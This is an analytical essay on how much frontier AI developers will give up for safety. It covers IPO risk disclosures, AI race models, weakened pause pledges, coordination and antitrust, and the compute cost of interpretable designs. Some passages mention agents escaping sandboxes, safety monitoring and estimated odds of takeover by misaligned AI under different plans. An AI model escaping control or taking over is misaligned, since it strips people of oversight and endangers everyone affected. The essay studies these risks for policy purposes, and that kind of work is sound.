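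Anthropic's IPO filing contains 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In these warnings, Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends on building the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warned that the Pentagon dispute might cause "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

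The filing does not appear to give a figure for spending on safety. Companies usually report research and development as a single expense, so the omission isn't necessarily concealment. A separate figure would depend on which work Anthropic counted as safety, as a headcount does.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and playing down the danger as well. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not unilaterally slow frontier development.

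A prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue over false statements in it. US securities law lets them sue a company over a material untruth or omission in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. US courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when the harm has already happened. In October, seven months after the designation, Anthropic wrote that it "may" lose material revenue. That is some evidence, though not proof, that it had not yet lost enough revenue to matter to investors.

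The same law encourages companies to list every danger their lawyers can think of, since a warning protects them if things go wrong. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn about changes in government policy. A long list of possible losses is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expected to bear them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors. This is unsurprising, because the filing's legal purpose is to inform people buying shares.

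Anthropic also wanted investors to buy, so it had a reason to avoid suggesting that it would give up large profits. Amodei had a reason to stress the sacrifice when he answered Calvin, a critic from the safety movement, in the same month. He called Anthropic's choices "very costly to us commercially". Both descriptions may be accurate, since a few hundred million dollars is a lot to give up for safety but very little to someone investing in a company worth $1 trillion.

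## How rivals change the cost a developer will accept

A safety measure that slows a developer's research can also send its customers to rivals that have not adopted the measure. Suppose slowing down would cost a developer 10 in postponed revenue and 30 in customers who leave for a faster competitor. If it slows down alone, c is 40, but if every competitor slows equally, c is only 10 because customers have no faster competitor to leave for. A developer whose V + P is 25 would therefore refuse to slow down alone but agree to do it jointly, even though its values are the same.

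Rivals can also change the benefit of slowing down. If a less careful company takes the lead and builds the dangerous model anyway, slowing down prevents less harm, so V is smaller. If a developer refuses to slow down alone, its refusal therefore puts an upper bound only on what it would give up alone.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

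A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care which of them succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ is how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 2, the range of capabilities is twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

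Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

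Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, because a team that is unlikely to win anyway has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. With five teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

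When every team's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2. It gives up its whole lead for safety but no more, because any further precaution would let the second team win.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. That result depends on each team choosing its safety level once and not responding to the others. Real developers watch one another and can change pace at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that do this. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk losing all their future profits whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research.

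The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high they hold back without any agreement, because neither wants to lose everything. At risk levels in between, racing and holding back are both stable, so two firms with the same values could do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have internal AI systems far stronger than the ones they sell.

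A developer's position in the race may matter as well as its values. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of private risk, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. If companies behave similarly, one that accepts a large safety cost while ahead may refuse the same cost after a rival overtakes it.

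### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and accepts a permanent 20 percent slowdown. Each month it makes 0.8 months' worth of progress while the rival makes a full month's worth, so the lead shrinks by 0.2 months. The rival catches up after 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 months. The lead would last five years with a 5 percent slowdown and six months with a 50 percent slowdown.

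OpenAI's two-week pause could reduce its lead by at most about half a month, whereas a permanent 20 percent slowdown would reduce it by that much every two and a half months.

Actual leads can be much shorter than three months. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's best public model was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, which is about three weeks of progress at the usual rate. If that was Anthropic's true lead, a 20 percent slowdown would have used it up in 15 weeks. The measurement is too imprecise to rely on, but a lead that small would help explain why neither company thinks it has much time to spare.

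A measure that takes 20 percent of a developer's research compute might slow it by less than 20 percent, though. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a developer left with 80 percent of its research compute does research at about 89 percent of full speed, and a three-month lead lasts 28 months. But if AI systems do much of the research, having weaker models would also slow a developer's research, so it could fall behind faster than this calculation implies.

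If the rival accepts the same slowdown, both companies reach each level of capability later, but the leader stays ahead. A developer that plans only a year ahead might accept a 20 percent slowdown on its own, while one that expects the most valuable systems to arrive in two years might accept it only if its rivals do too.

### What one developer can achieve alone

Gan uses a model of three competing developers to estimate how much difference a common rule would make. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. A developer that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5.

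Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a developer will accept it. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, but a developer in the race requires 0.083, about 33 times as much.

Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083 difference. Another 0.005 arises because each developer ignores the two thirds of the danger from its speed that falls on the other two. These developers care only about their own profits, so they would accept far more delay under a common rule even if V were zero.

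The factor of 33 comes from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of real companies. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and took several other numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Weaker competition would give a smaller factor.

In the main scenario, the race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that applies to all three developers stretches this period to 69 months and reduces the chance to 6 percent. If one developer adopts the slower pace while the other two continue at full speed, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 61 percent, because each developer accounts for a third of the hazard. The slower developer's chance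 of winning falls from one in three to about one in a hundred.

Gan finds that rivals would partly slow down in response to such extreme restraint, so the true reduction in risk would be somewhat larger. Even so, the careful developer would give up nearly all its chance of the prize for a small part of the safety that a common rule would bring. A developer that values safety highly could still refuse that trade.

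### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Developers have written some of this reasoning into their safety frameworks, as OpenAI did when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

Before relaxing its safety requirements in response to a rival, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed and then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the weaker requirements did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI therefore committed to doing somewhat more for safety than its least careful serious competitor, but not to any fixed amount.

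The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help them, so it has less reason to accept the drawbacks of refusing. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape from a sandbox, so matching the rival's lower standard would add a second source of risk.

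Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. In version 3, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to delay development only under conditions that include a significant lead over its competitors.

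Anthropic argued that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, and said that careful developers who stopped would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also thought no company could meet some of the requirements for the most dangerous models without outside help.

The new condition closely resembles the leading team's choice in the race model. If Anthropic held back only while it stayed ahead, it could use a three-month lead to stop completely for up to three months or to work at 80 percent speed for up to 15 months. With no lead, it would not delay under this promise, however dangerous its models were.

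Competition alone does not explain why Anthropic changed its mind. It already had strong rivals in 2023, when it made the unconditional promise, and OpenAI was ahead of it. But by 2026 its models were much closer to the level at which the promise might have forced it to stop. The change in the text could mean that Anthropic had learned a unilateral pause would do less good than it had thought, or that it had been willing to promise a pause only while one seemed remote.

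The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, found in the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of them cited competitors' behaviour as a condition. The index's reviewers said these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the board.

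For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, research and news reports published up to 3 June, along with a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. The institute averaged the experts' grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

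Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers with other views might have given higher grades. The finding about pledges depends less on judgement, since anyone can compare the old and new documents. But it covers what companies promise, not what they do, and OpenAI unilaterally stopped some of its training only weeks after the institute published the index.

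### Proposals to slow down together

As developers weakened their individual pledges, they began to call for collective ones. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers to agree on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. Anthropic acknowledged that one company could pause immediately, but said this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change who was ahead (quoted in Dawn).

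On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* also lists Jan Leike, now at Anthropic.

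A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted that day shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies want the ability to slow down. It is much weaker evidence of what the companies would give up, because the signatories ask for tools that someone might use later. Fortune (2026) described the tools' purpose as slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary".

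Sam Altman told reporters the next day that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this comparison is too pessimistic if the risk is high enough, because each firm can then do best by holding back when the other does.

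*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A joint pause in training would have freed some chips for customers without letting rivals get ahead. Altman may have been entirely sincere, but OpenAI would have got some commercial benefit.

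On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in announcing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint agreement that was not about speed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

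Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Even so, if all three developers in the model raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Part of the benefit is lost because safer development makes racing more attractive, so the developers spend 75 percent of their compute on capability research instead of 50. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

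An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors, and Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). It may therefore be impossible for now to get every serious competitor to take part, so a company gives up almost nothing by promising to slow down only if they all do.

Anthropic took the same position in its October prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The prospectus also presents using AI to build better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Hosting evaluators costs far less than slowing development, so Anthropic has offered to accept only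 the smaller cost on its own.

OpenAI asked more of the industry on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

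OpenAI's post proposing limits on AI says, "We would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders" human control. Taken literally, this means OpenAI would give up the most valuable product it could ever build. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, nobody can calculate what the proposal would cost OpenAI.

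The post also says that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules are needed to keep careful companies from falling behind. This shows that OpenAI can accept at least a short pause without waiting for its rivals.

### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products later resembles the kind it was written to prevent. A good motive may not be a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

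An agreement between developers to train no model above a certain level is hard to defend legally because it limits what they sell. They take much less legal risk by sharing information about security flaws or agreeing on how to test for dangerous capabilities. To limit training, the companies could ask Congress to exempt their agreement or to impose the limit by law, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

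This obstacle exists for a good reason. Developers spend enormous sums trying to outdo one another, and all of them could save money by slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention fear it would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Companies could gain so much from a joint slowdown that they would welcome it even if they put no value on safety. Their support for a slowdown is therefore better evidence of V when the proposal also limits what they can gain, for instance by leaving smaller competitors free to catch up.

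Antitrust law explains why the companies have not signed a private agreement on speed, but it does not prevent any of them from slowing down alone or lobbying for binding rules. OpenAI says it is lobbying for such rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including some he said it had not endorsed before.

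### Would developers pay more if everyone had to?

One reading of this record is that competition makes developers give up far less for safety than they would like to. The race models support this reading, as do several companies' requests for rules that would bind them as well as their rivals. A company with a lead of only a few weeks would soon lose it by slowing down permanently on its own, and might then have less influence over how anyone builds AI.

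Developers may instead be using the need for coordination as an excuse to give up little for safety now. The Future of Life Institute observes that the pause companies call for would begin only if several developers in several countries stopped together on identical, verifiable terms, and that no company has committed to stopping first. Since these conditions may never be met, a developer can publicly support a pause without expecting to have to stop.

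In its index, the institute also urged Anthropic to reverse its February change and restore the credibility of its commitments. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in a remark quoted by Axios that AI companies acknowledged the great risks of superintelligence but "continue racing to build it".

Anthropic has answered this charge in its published reasoning by arguing that leaving the race would hand the lead to someone less careful. The argument is coherent, and in Gan's model one company's withdrawal does leave most of the danger in place. But any developer that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, whatever its actual conduct. It can also use the argument to justify almost any speed, because it can always say that slowing down would let a worse company win.

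The two readings predict different behavior when a safety measure would not affect a developer's lead. A company held back only by competition should readily adopt such a measure. Publishing a system card takes some staff time but barely slows research, yet OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Competition is also a weak excuse for how OpenAI treated the Superalignment team in 2023, when it had a popular product and a strong position. The company had voluntarily promised compute to the team, knowing it had rivals. These cases suggest that competition is not the only thing that keeps safety spending low.

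Other cases fit the more generous reading better. OpenAI stopped some of its training while competitors continued, and Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry. A company gives up much less with these measures than with a permanent slowdown, so it could accept them alone and still be sincere in insisting on coordination for anything larger.

A developer could make its position clearer by publishing a precise conditional offer. For example, it might promise to cut its capability research by 20 percent for a year if three named rivals did the same under a named inspector, subject to legal approval. The developer would give up nothing unless the others accepted, so it could not cite the danger of falling behind as a reason to stay silent. None of the proposals from June to November 2026 combined a slowdown of a stated size, a list of the companies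 that would have to join and a way to check compliance.

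## From the costs paid so far to a much larger permanent one

Most of the safety costs that developers have accepted either ended within months or came from additions to a product that otherwise stayed the same. A safer design that needed several times the compute of its rivals would instead require a developer to replace its main product and bear the extra cost for as long as it used the design. No developer has yet had to choose whether to adopt a working design of this kind, so predicting what one would do means extrapolating from smaller costs.

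An AI system limited to concepts that people can read remains a good test case, although a developer that used 100 times the usual compute to build one would still get a model that is only partly readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated method for explaining single weights. Among the nonzero weights with a large effect on a model's predictions, the method explained up to 20 to 30 percent in sparse models and 0 to 3 percent in ordinary ones. Some of the other weights may make sense only in combination.

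### One-off costs, additions and replacements

Suppose each month of progress adds 10 to a company's monthly revenue. If the company delays one model by four months and then catches up, it loses 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. If a safer design keeps it four months behind permanently, it loses 40 every month, or 480 a year. The permanent lag costs more than the single delay after two and a half months. A company's record of accepting four-month delays would therefore be weak evidence of whether it would accept a permanent four-month lag.

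OpenAI's monitoring is a recurring cost, but it is separate from the model. OpenAI can narrow the monitoring for one kind of work, and engineers can make it cheaper without retraining the model, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. A developer that adopts a new model design, however, has to commit to it before training starts. If the model disappoints, the developer may have no equally good ordinary model to sell instead.

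Developers can also keep an ordinary model as the product and study a readable one to understand it. Gao and colleagues trained a readable, sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one and linked the two with "bridges", which convert the internal signals of one into those of the other. This avoids running the sparse model for every customer, but customers still depend on a model that nobody can read directly, and the researchers' conclusions are only as accurate as the conversion.

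A replacement can also change whether the product makes money. In late 2025, OpenAI spent about 30 cents of each dollar from paying users on running its models for them. At the same prices, a design that needed twice the compute to run would raise this to 60 cents, and one that needed ten times as much would raise it to $3. Above about 3.3 times, OpenAI would lose money on every sale unless it raised its prices, so its acceptance of a 20 percent overhead is poor evidence about whether it would accept one that large.

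### How far behind a costly design would be

A developer with a fixed training budget can still use a design that needs more compute, but its models will be less capable than its rivals' until better algorithms make up the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast algorithms improve. It uses scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. It then estimates, from three families of Meta's Llama models, how much capability rises with training compute when the training method stays the same, and attributes the rest of the progress among leading models to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to about a sixth each year.

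A design that needs six times the compute is therefore about a year behind. More generally, if a design needs k times the compute and algorithms become g times more efficient each year, the design lags by 12 × ln k ÷ ln g months. For k = 10 and g = 6, that is 12 × 2.30 ÷ 1.79, or about 15 months.

| Compute needed, compared with an ordinary design | Lag if algorithms improve 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 9 times a year | Lag at the full pace of the frontier |
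|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.0 months | 1.2 months | 1.0 month | 0.7 months |
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.8 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 31 months | 25 months | 17 months |

The threefold rate is an older estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses. The ninefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues' analysis of the most efficient models at each date. Their results for the three Llama families ranged from almost no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. At that highest rate, a design that needed ten times the compute would be seven months behind.

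The last column allows for growing budgets. According to Ho and colleagues, leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, and the rest came mainly from more compute. The 15-month figure is the time a tenfold design would take to match today's ordinary models on today's budget. If the developer and its rivals all kept increasing their budgets at the usual rate, the developer would stay about eight months behind.

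All these figures assume that the safer design benefits from new algorithms as much as an ordinary one does, needs the same multiple of compute at every size, and doesn't slow the developer's research. On those assumptions, the lag stays constant. A permanent research slowdown would put the developer further behind every year. This would happen if each experiment also took ten times the compute, because the developer would learn more slowly.

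The lag of about a month at 1.2 times is similar to delays that developers have accepted. OpenAI held its largest RL run for up to 38 days in the summer of 2026, and went without the improvements in GPT-6.1 Astra for up to seven weeks that autumn. The 4.6-month lag for a twofold design is near the top of the range. Anthropic held back its first Claude for perhaps three to five months to avoid starting a race, and safety work accounts for at most four months of GPT-4's preparation. No developer in this record has delayed a commercial model by 15 months for safety, and OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 involved a model that it gave away. All of these delays were temporary, so they don't establish that a developer would accept even a one-month lag permanently.

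A developer could buy more chips to avoid falling behind. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a fifth of that went into training its main models, a design that needed 1.2 times the compute would cost an extra $2 billion a year, and one that needed twice as much would cost an extra $10 billion. A design that needed ten times as much would cost an extra $90 billion, which is more than OpenAI's whole compute budget.

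### A fixed budget or a price for risk

Whether past spending predicts how a developer will respond to a larger cost depends on how it makes such decisions. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, describes a model of these decisions in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the model, a developer can make an AI system safer only by making it less useful, for example slower or more expensive, and it will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. Safety can improve if researchers invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or if people persuade the developer to give up more.

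Shlegeris describes two situations in which the model works well. In the first, valuable employees negotiate with a developer that is less worried than they are, and it agrees to safety measures up to a fixed total cost. The employees then choose the measures that reduce risk most within that limit. In the second, the developer shares safety advocates' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because it fears what a rival would do with the lead. It weighs the danger from its own AI against the danger of being slow, so it will accept a larger cost for a larger reduction in risk.

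Suppose a developer accepts a safety measure that takes 2 percent of its compute and reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, then refuses a measure that would take another 8 percent and reduce the chance by one more point. If the developer has a fixed compute budget for safety, that budget is at least 2 percent of its compute and less than 10 percent. If it instead gives up compute in proportion to the risk removed, it will give up at least 2 percent of its compute per percentage point of risk, but less than 8 percent.

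Someone then offers the developer a readable design that needs twice the compute, and so takes half of what the developer has, but reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 30 percentage points. A developer with a fixed budget refuses, because 50 percent is at least five times its limit. The other developer accepts, because the design takes only 1.7 percent of its compute per point. The same record leads to opposite predictions. In the V + P rule, the second developer's V grows with the risk removed, while the first will not exceed a fixed total, however much safety it gets.

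OpenAI's conduct in 2026 looks more like a willingness to give up more for safety when doing so removes more risk. It paused training and expanded its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when it had much stronger evidence of danger. But it also had more to gain for itself from avoiding another incident by then, so a company without that willingness might have done the same. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team looks more like a small fixed budget, since it gave the team 1 to 2 percent of its compute for a problem it called critical to its mission.

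In an earlier post, *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagined a careless company where only ten employees were seriously worried about misalignment. He thought they might get 3 percent of the compute if their measures didn't make anyone else's work harder. One commenter thought 0.3 percent was more realistic, and that almost every useful measure would affect other people's work. Another observed that 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which by one estimate came to between 0.5 and 2 percent of four years' compute. A new design for the main product would change the work of nearly everyone in the company, so ten people could not impose it even if they had the compute.

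Shlegeris also warns that neither kind of budget predicts much when a developer is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because it then chooses the cheapest measures that please those groups, whether or not they remove much risk. A readable design might have an advantage because outside inspectors could examine it, but the developer would have a reason to find the cheapest way to make the model look readable.

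### Plans that spend different amounts of lead time

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed sorting possible futures into four plans, A to D, according to how much governments and developers would do to reduce the risk. He and five others wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026 that develops the plans in detail. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt thinks Plan A "isn't likely to happen", according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, but considers it worth pushing for.

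In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) summarises the estimates. Eli Lifland, another of the six, estimated the times and the chances of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, but says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | How the slowdown happens | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Odds that the plan happens |
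|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and verify it | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese projects to gain time | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation slows American developers | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading developer spends part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Developers race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

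Plan C takes only about a month longer than Plan D, but Lifland estimates that it is 15 percentage points more likely to avoid a takeover. If he is right, a month of delay at the right moment, along with the safety work a more careful developer would do, removes a lot of risk. A developer that decides how much to give up for safety based on how much risk that removes should readily accept this trade.

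*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's advice for a developer in Plan C. They assume the developer is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and budgets stay flat, a one-month lead is enough for a design that needs about 1.2 times the compute, and a 12-month lead is enough for one that needs six times. If everyone's budgets keep growing, a 12-month lead could be enough for a design that needs about 26 times the compute. In either case the developer would use up its whole lead, and Greenblatt and Larsen think it should keep some in reserve.

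They would also use most of the lead late, once AI systems can do much of the safety research, because each month of delay would then allow more research. Adopting a costly design today would use up the lead on models that are less dangerous and less useful for research. A developer could therefore be willing to give up many months for safety and still have a good reason to refuse a permanent cost now.

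Greenblatt also converts effort into time in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which considers handing AI development over to trustworthy AI systems. He measures the extra work of keeping each new generation trustworthy by the extra lead those systems would need, and uses three months as an example. The work could be negligible, or ten times the effort spent on capabilities. He expects this ratio to fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful, because this safety work depends more on thinking and less on compute than capabilities research does.

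Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors who are racing hard to reject any alignment method that remains expensive, even if the leading developer gives it to them. The leader would then have to stay ahead of them, persuade governments to require the method, or find a way to stop them. It could also stop making its models more capable, let others overtake it and put all its resources into safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might later look like the obviously moral choice, but that few companies would make it because their chief executives will push to stay ahead.

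In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan C, American companies tell the president that they "can spend 20% of our compute on safety research" and stay ahead of China. That would leave 80 percent for everything else, so the same work would need 1.25 times the compute. By the same calculation, it would delay them by about six weeks. Even this fairly careful scenario doesn't include a sacrifice as large as doubling the compute for every model.

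### What could raise or lower the limit

If a developer decides how much to give up for a safety measure by how much risk it removes, clear evidence of danger could make the developer willing to give up more, because it would expect the same measure to prevent more harm. Shlegeris thinks such evidence can persuade a developer that shares one's values but is less worried, though he also expects it to be confusing enough for developers to dismiss some of it. A break-in is harder to dismiss than an argument about future models, which may be why OpenAI did more in a few weeks of 2026 than Leike's team had persuaded it to do in a year.

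A bigger lead would help for a different reason. Once a developer is well ahead, further progress adds less to its position, so it can more easily give up progress for safety. Shlegeris thinks this effect is weaker than it seems, because advances reach rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

Regulation could make developers give up more for safety than they would choose to, while reducing how much each loses to its competitors. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that companies might have to use a minimum share of their compute, say 25 percent, for safety work that outsiders can see. A company that did this alone would fall about two months behind if budgets stayed flat, but if every company did it, none would fall behind the others.

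When safeguards get cheaper, a developer with a fixed safety budget can add more of them. If the budget is 20 percent and the cost of monitoring falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, the developer can add another measure that costs 15 percent. It might equally decide that it is now safe enough and spend the savings on its products.

Shareholders could push the other way. Suppose investors value a company at 25 times its annual profit. A one-time safety cost of $1 billion would then reduce its value by about $1 billion, but a cost of $1 billion every year would reduce it by $25 billion. Anthropic is now a public company and OpenAI is preparing to become one, so both have more reason than before to prefer temporary costs.

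Closer rivals would also lower the limit. The group behind *AI 2040* had expected the leading developers to be three to nine months apart. When it checked its predictions for 2025, it found a gap of zero to two months, according to Hamamoto. With flat budgets, a nine-month lead would cover a design that needed 3.8 times the compute, but a two-month lead would cover only 1.3 times.

### Keeping the costly system for the dangerous tasks

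A developer might avoid most of the cost by using the safer system only where a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose one task in 1,000 is that dangerous, and the safer system needs 100 times the compute to do it. If each ordinary task takes one unit of compute, the 1,000 tasks take 999 + 100 = 1,099 units, about 10 percent more than if all were ordinary. That is about half the overhead OpenAI accepted for its monitoring.

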